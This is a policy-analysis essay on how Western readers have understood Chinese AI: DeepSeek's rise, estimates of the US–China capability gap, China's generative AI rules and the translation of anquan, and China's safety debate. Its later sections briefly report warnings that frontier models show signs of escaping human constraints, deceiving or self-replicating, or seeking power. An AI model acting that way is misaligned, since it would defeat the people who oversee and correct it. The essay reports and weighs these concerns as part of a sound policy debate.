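Liang's interviews included information that the papers left out. In July 2024 he said that DeepSeek was pursuing artificial general intelligence, that nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas, and that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for the company but money never had been. He also estimated that the best Chinese developers might need four times as much computing power as the world's best to get the same result. This would have been very useful to English readers who wondered whether V2 was a fluke, but they had to wait until November to read it.

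Information also flowed the other way. To show how important DeepSeek was, 36Kr quoted the praise from SemiAnalysis and Clark, which fits Ding's account of how closely Chinese specialists follow English sources. Clark had joked that DeepSeek had managed to hire some of the "inscrutable wizards" who understand CUDA, Nvidia's notoriously difficult programming software, but in 36Kr's version, which ChinaTalk later translated back into English, DeepSeek had "hired a group of unfathomable geniuses". Liang answered "There are no wizards" when the interviewer asked him about these people.

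Before R1, Chinese specialists probably knew of DeepSeek as a clever, low-priced competitor but did not expect it to rival OpenAI. Schneider and colleagues write that before December 2024 DeepSeek "was rarely mentioned in China's AI community". That is hard to reconcile with the price war, in which ByteDance and Alibaba cut their prices in response to DeepSeek. 36Kr had also listed DeepSeek among China's seven large-model start-ups.

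There is good evidence that DeepSeek's rise surprised people in China's AI industry. On 26 January 2025, the day before Nvidia's fall, the Chinese investment firm Shixiang gathered dozens of researchers, investors and engineers behind closed doors to make sense of DeepSeek. Its summary of the discussion, which Schneider and colleagues translated, mentions a "relative dearth of high-quality information" about the company. It also says that outsiders used to think China was two years behind the United States, and that DeepSeek had shown the gap to be three to nine months. That new estimate was an impression formed in an excited week, and the summary gives no method for it.

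The summary attributes the old estimate to outsiders, but insiders shared it. Liang said in July 2024 that "we often say" there is a gap of one or two years, and the Chinese researchers cited in "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" put it at two or three. These people could read everything about DeepSeek in Chinese and still underestimated how close a Chinese company was. This is the strongest evidence that language was not the main cause of the surprise.

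Westerners who read Chinese had a mixed record. ChinaTalk did well. Its November introduction called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch" and reported that a preview of R1 had already beaten o1 on several reasoning tests. But Patel, Nishball and Clark had drawn attention to the company six months earlier, working from an English paper.

Ding is the more awkward case. In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, a New Bazaar interview published on 19 December 2024, he said the "Illusion" essay showed that China was "still very much a fast follower", meaning its developers reproduce others' advances soon after they appear. He was summarising an argument from eighteen months earlier, so it would be unfair to treat this as a forecast. He also said that one handicap the essay identified, a shortage of good Chinese-language data, had eased a little because Chinese labs were now training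 on English as well.

R1 arguably fits the label "follower", since it reproduced what o1 could do, but latent attention does not, because DeepSeek invented it and leading American labs then took an interest. The label also fails to distinguish a company that takes two years to catch up from one that takes four months, though investors and governments would treat them very differently.

### Kuo's verdict and the charge of hindsight

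In the article that attributed the cost to R1, Kuo argued that the West's surprise was "in itself surprising". China had been training huge numbers of engineers, building computing infrastructure and directing money towards AI for most of a decade. Export controls then pushed its developers to use chips more efficiently. Kuo therefore saw rapid progress as "all but inevitable", and thought those who judged China only by its access to Nvidia's chips had missed it.

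Kuo was right that the conditions for DeepSeek's success existed, but he wrote this in June 2025, and his argument does not show when that success would come. Most of the same conditions held in 2021 and 2022, so anyone relying on them would have expected excellent Chinese language models by 2023, when the models were still well behind. DeepSeek also looks unlike a typical product of national strategy. High-Flyer paid for it, it had no outside investors, and Mok thinks the state is unlikely to have planned its rise. Kuo's factors make it unsurprising that some Chinese company would do well, but they do not explain why a hedge fund's offshoot succeeded before Baidu.

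People on the forum LessWrong had a similar argument over a post called *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*. It collected old predictions, including the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy's statement that there was no appreciable risk from non-Western countries, and accused the community of "a systematic underestimation" that it had never acknowledged. One commenter replied that almost nobody had heard of DeepSeek before V3, so predicting its success would have meant saying that some unknown Chinese lab would soon do something great, which is too vague to be much of a forecast. Another thought everyone had expected China to follow quickly. Leahy answered that his remark came from a two-year-old podcast and had been accurate when he made it.

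The commenters have a point about several of the quotations, which concern what the Chinese government wants. R1 is a private company's model, so its quality is poor evidence of that and does not refute those who predicted that Beijing would put stability ahead of a race to general intelligence. But Leahy's prediction failed, and so did the general belief that Chinese labs were too far behind to matter.

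The claim that nobody had heard of DeepSeek is weaker, because Clark and SemiAnalysis had both published on it seven months before V3. The charge of hindsight therefore applies to R1 and the crash, but much less to DeepSeek's emergence as a serious competitor. Most people lacked a reason to pay attention. Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1 that Patel and colleagues considered about as good, but it attracted none of the same excitement. They suggested that poor marketing was one reason and that R1 being "a Chinese surprise" was another. People who expect little from Chinese companies will not look for their papers, whatever language they are written in.

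### The gap since R1

Opinion soon swung the other way. China's Daily Economic News quoted experts as saying that China had caught up with the United States, and someone in the LessWrong discussion said China was "now in the lead". Other Chinese companies followed DeepSeek with strong open-weight models. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) credits Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 with showing in July 2025 that a start-up without a hedge fund behind it could do the same. But CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a later version of Kimi K2 released that November and found that it was the best Chinese model yet and that the United States still led.

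Chinese developers were often more cautious than their admirers. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap might be widening. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, speakers blamed a shortage of computing power, as American infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger. Tang's caution is fairly convincing because Zhipu had just raised money on the Hong Kong stock market, which gave him good reason to sound confident. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, was more hopeful and thought China could catch up in three to five years.

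In May 2026, CAISI (2026) made the most careful estimate of the gap, judging that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a method from the statistics of school exams, in which each model *i* has an ability score θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty score δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). CAISI chose the scores that best fitted the results and converted them to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about twelve times as high.

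DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. They differ from CAISI's results mostly because of the choice of tests. V4 did very well on published mathematics problems but scored 44% on a private software test on which GPT-5.5 scored 78%. As an American agency, CAISI may prefer to find an American lead, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report.

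Later headlines in 2026 were mixed. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the performance gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% by October. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, or imitating stronger models.

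These estimates conflict less than they seem to. A gap of a few per cent can amount to many months, because the best models all score close to the maximum on easier tests. CAISI placed V4 eight months behind, yet in its results V4 scored 90% on a set of difficult science questions, about 6% below GPT-5.5's 96%. Eight months also represents a larger difference in ability than it did in 2024 if American models are now improving faster, as METR found at Anthropic.

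It is harder to measure how much of China's position depends on American technology. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a House committee in April that China's best models trailed by "several months or more". He accepted that Chinese labs had distilled American models on a large scale, but argued that this could not fully explain their progress because the labs were also publishing real innovations. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, think analysts should separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets through distillation, smuggled chips and other American sources. They ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. A lab that relies on copying would slow down too, while one that can produce its own ideas, as DeepSeek did with V2, might catch up.

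## Reading China's AI rules and safety debate from abroad, 2021–2026

Foreigners can test a Chinese model for themselves, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's V4, but they have to infer what the Chinese government fears from laws, speeches and essays. A language gap should therefore do more harm here than in comparisons of chips or benchmark scores. Much of the difficulty comes from the common word *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security", so an English translator usually has to pick one.

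In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets China's domestic goals about once every five years. Its resolution contained 300 reforms over 50 pages, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. The official English translation of one reform was "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) points out that translations of some earlier documents had used "security" instead. The clause seems to be about models that malfunction or escape control if the word is "safety", but about hackers, foreign propaganda and threats to Party rule if it is "security".

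The context allows both readings. The Central Committee listed AI with cybersecurity and biosecurity, but also with natural disasters, which no one causes deliberately. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) took the resolution as a sign that AI safety had "moved rapidly up the Party's agenda". That is a fair inference about priority, but it leaves open which kind of *anquan* had moved up. The official translators were also writing for foreigners, and the Chinese word had not changed, so their switch to "safety" may show how Beijing wanted to sound abroad.

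Translators at CSET, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, dealt with the problem more openly. They warn in a footnote to their English version of a draft AI law by Chinese scholars that the translator chose "safety" or "security" case by case. But sometimes the writer means both. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, promises to ensure "AI safety" and to address threats to "national security" in a single sentence of the English text of its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*. The Chinese text uses *anquan* for both "safety" and "security".

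### The 2023 rules for generative AI

When Eric Schmidt played down Chinese regulation in 2021, Chinese officials had been working towards AI rules for about four years. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Matt Sheehan traced how two worries moved through the Chinese bureaucracy between 2017 and 2020. One was that Toutiao, a news app that used algorithms to choose stories for its readers, weakened the Party's hold on the national narrative. The other was about face-swapping videos, which caught the public's attention and led regulators to consider deepfakes. Rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and then generative AI followed. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan counts them among the world's first binding national regulations on AI.

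The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments for a month. It issued the final version on 10 July. The two texts differ a good deal, and Sun and Zeng compared them in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*.

| Matter | April draft | July final |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services for "the public", left undefined | Exempts organisations that build or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China; covers foreign services that the Chinese public can reach |
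| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must "take effective measures to improve" its quality |
| Illegal output | Providers must stop the model generating it again within three months | Providers must stop it, remove it and report it to the CAC |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; suspension or termination of the service | Suspension of the service |
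| Users' duties | None | Users too must uphold "Core Socialist Values" |

Six other agencies joined the CAC in issuing the final text, which added three articles promoting innovation. Sun and Zeng think many of the changes came from comments by companies such as Baidu and SenseTime and by research institutes tied to the industry ministry.

In June 2023, "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" cited the draft's demand for truthful training data. The CAC had already approved the softer version internally on 23 May, but it was not public until July. Toner, Xiao and Ding had understood the draft correctly, and a better translation would not have shown them that it was out of date.

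Several clauses support the view that the rules are mainly a tool of censorship. Article 4 contains the duty to uphold socialist values. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator only if a service could sway public opinion or mobilise society, so the requirement depends on political influence rather than technical danger. Article 20 lets the CAC have foreign services blocked. A company that doesn't offer its model to the public is exempt, however capable the model is. Lee (2026) makes the general case for this reading in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, arguing that the Party's immediate concern is keeping its command over information, data and social order. Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded.

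Sheehan reads the same rules as practical regulation that determines how companies build and deploy algorithms and what they must disclose, and he thinks regulators elsewhere can learn from them. The clauses on data quality, users' complaints and service agreements support his reading. So does the consultation, in which companies objected to unworkable demands and officials dropped them. He also acknowledges the censorship, and begins his history of the rules with the Party's worry about Toutiao.

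The two readings are compatible, because the rules seem to be real regulation in which politics is the least negotiable part. When officials revised them, they gave way to pressure from companies on accuracy, privacy and fines, but extended the duty to uphold socialist values. They also relaxed one rule that affected political content, the three-month deadline, probably because developers could not reliably meet it.

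Enforcement followed the same pattern. Concordia AI counted 302 registered AI systems by the end of 2024 and compares registration to licensing. Regulators get access to a model before its release and test it against a bank of questions, and both provincial and national authorities must approve its registration. Most of the questions concern banned content, discrimination and commercial violations. But the technical document behind the tests also lists deceptive and self-replicating models as long-term risks, which readers would not expect in a censorship document.

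### What the censorship reading leaves out

Later rules are harder to explain as censorship. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, describes several in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* (2026), an opinion piece for the *Financial Times* that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic. When she visited China in the summer of 2026, many technology companies told her they were worried about a new regulation on companion chatbots, which is meant to stop conversations that lead users to harm or kill themselves. Some had pulled their AI agents from app stores as a precaution.

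In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court held that the makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property, in cases ranging from self-driving cars to discriminatory pricing. Academics with government ties have proposed going further by making AI providers prove they were not at fault. Other courts have ruled for workers who lost their jobs to AI.

Sacks accepts that the Party answers public complaints partly to stay in power. The leadership took notice of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan after taxi drivers protested. But elected governments also regulate to stay in power, and a rule against chatbots that encourage suicide protects users whatever the government's motive.

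Some newer proposals concern security in the narrower sense. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on foreigners' access to China's most advanced models. An English reader who had learned from the Third Plenum that Beijing was now interested in AI "safety" would not have expected such limits.

### Does China discuss catastrophic risk?

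Sacks often hears Western commentators say that American safety researchers want to protect humanity while China wants only to protect the Communist Party. She writes that they use this claim as a reason not to adopt new safeguards in the United States.

Some Chinese experts were already warning about catastrophic AI risk in 2018, contrary to the belief that they ignore it. In an essay that year, Zhou Zhihua, a leading computer scientist at Nanjing University, argued that serious researchers should not try to build strong AI, meaning machines with minds comparable to ours. In another essay, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang warned about a machine that could reflect on its own rules and change them. Ding had drawn attention to both essays in English by early 2019.

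Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, found that Chinese institutions published about 18 papers a month on the safety of frontier models in 2024, up from seven in 2023. The number of research groups that regularly led such work rose from 11 to 24 between May and December. At a conference in June 2024, the head of the start-up Baichuan compared artificial general intelligence (AGI) to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction.

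Concordia AI has an interest in finding concern about safety, and its review deliberately focuses on experts who have expressed it. The review therefore shows that the debate exists, but not how many Chinese experts take part. By Concordia AI's own figures, safety and governance took up 15 of the 107 forums at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, but none of the seven AI forums at Beijing's Zhongguancun Forum. Many Chinese people find talk of AI doomsday remote and Western, according to *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), which The Straits Times reprinted from *The New York Times*. The reporter, Lily Kuo, suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and rounding up whoever was responsible.

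China's leadership has become more explicit about human control of AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that AI must always remain "under human control". He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026) added that without reins it might become a wild horse that people cannot ride.

The strongest statement came on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance") that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Sheehan called this the strongest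 language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative.

In English, "intelligence explosion" is a technical term for AI that rapidly improves itself, but jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take the original, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), as a looser "burst" of intelligence. This leaves open whether the journal endorsed a particular theory of how AI takes off, but its warning about human survival is equally clear under either reading.

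The warning also takes up only a sentence or two of a long essay. Qing Yuan gives much more space to the gap between rich and poor countries, the weakness of international rule-making and the harm done by unilateral export controls. Qing Yuan does not call for a slowdown, and asks for room to experiment as well as safety red lines. Some readers may treat the essay as the journal's view and not as policy. But the editors repeated the warning eleven days later in an extract on their website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so it is unlikely to have been a slip.

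### Words and what the labs do

Sceptics accept that these texts exist but doubt that they matter. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes Beijing's talk of governance as a diplomatic campaign. The *Qiushi* essay partly fits that description, since it promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in 2026.

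Lee's objection is more damaging and concerns power inside China. The security ministry and the CAC want control, while the planning and industry ministries want speed. The government's "AI+" plan aims for use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The people who worry about losing control of AI have much less authority than either camp. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk, beginning with hostile forces using fake videos to stir up unrest.

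We also know little about what the companies do. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments in December 2024, but Concordia AI found the details of implementation unclear. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute says that Chinese labs take AGI more seriously than most people believe, but expect to "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. jacquesthibs has the impression that the labs believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, which would make the worst scenarios seem less urgent to them. The companies that spoke to Sacks were worried about breaking the chatbot rules, which fits Lee's view that the regulator is a more immediate threat to a Chinese developer than a future catastrophe.

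There are some signs that China is taking AI safety more seriously. In September 2026, a body linked to the CAC published a risk report that covers catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence and recommends testing systems before deployment. Sacks thinks a reader could mistake it for an American or European memo. By December, the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke thought China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue (*The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

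However, Beijing would not slow down. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed pacing frontier AI worldwide with China's cooperation, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". An analyst at the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

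This is good evidence of what China will agree to, but poor evidence that it doesn't discuss the danger. President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" in the same month, and few would conclude from this that Americans have no safety debate. Westerners often judge China by its government and the United States by its researchers. Lee compares the two governments and notes that neither agreed to slow anything down when Xi visited Washington that month, though they agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

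The language gap explains only some of this. Reading Chinese helps with the *Qiushi* essay and Chen's list of risks, but English speakers could already have known that the debate existed. Premier Li Qiang called human control of AI a red line at Davos in January 2024, and two months later Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on five red lines, including AI that copies itself or seeks power.

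### Who translates, and what it can't fix

Ding's newsletter is now one of many English-language sources on Chinese AI. DigiChina, which began at New America and moved to Stanford, has translated laws and policy documents. CSET translates policy papers and draft laws, and its Emerging Technology Observatory runs Scout, a tool that finds and summarises Chinese articles on technology. Concordia AI follows safety research, standards and diplomacy. ChinaTalk is best for interviews and current industry debates.

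Chinese writing on AI can reach English readers quickly, though Liang Wenfeng's second interview took four months in 2024. In September 2026, a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote a blog post about living alongside superhuman AI. Five days later, ChinaTalk published *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), which included translated passages from the post. The LessWrong post on the *Qiushi* essay also took five days. Both Chinese texts were striking enough to attract attention, so less striking ones may still take longer.

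Machine translation has removed much of the remaining delay for anyone who has a text and wants its rough meaning. It used to make serious mistakes. In ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, from around early 2024, Ding translated an article by a professional translator who had tested Google Translate and ChatGPT on an English sentence about "limited evidence" that bilingual children learn to speak more slowly. Academics use that phrase to mean there isn't enough evidence, but both tools produced Chinese meaning that there was some. A woman arguing online had made the same mistake without using machine translation.

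Models have improved greatly since then, so this example is now mostly of historical interest. *Anquan* remains a problem because it can mean "safety" or "security," and even the best model has to choose one when the Chinese author left the meaning open. The model can explain the ambiguity, but a reader who doesn't know about the word won't think to ask.

Translators also can't recover what nobody wrote down. Liu predicted in his post that AI might bring about communism and greatly raise living standards, then broke off, adding in brackets that he was worried the post would not get past the censors. Most writers who censor themselves don't tell readers that they have left something out.

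Other texts exist, but readers abroad cannot get them. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut many foreign universities off from parts of its collection. China Heritage's *Watching China Watching* features a 2024 article by Jonah Victor about what he calls China's "thickening information fog". Company secrecy limits what Chinese readers can learn too. Liang's ambition to build AGI came up again in 2026 through a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting.

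A fluent translation can even mislead by making a text look more official than it is. The scholars' draft AI law reads like a statute in English, with numbered articles and legal definitions, but the government had not adopted it. Sun and Zeng called another draft, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a likely precursor to a national AI law. In January 2025 Concordia AI still could not say when, or whether, a first official draft would appear. The best translators add the missing context. Interpret: China, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, translated excerpts from *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, an official guide to the Third Plenum. It explains that publishers under two Party departments compiled the book, so readers know to take it more seriously than a professor's opinion.

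Many people also don't read what is available. In *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (September 2026), the academic Madeline Carr still had to explain that China already had an extensive system of AI rules, although the central ones had been available in English for years. Thompson kept meeting brilliant people in the AI industry who began, "Now, I'm not a China expert, but…", and then defended an American strategy that depended on what China would do.
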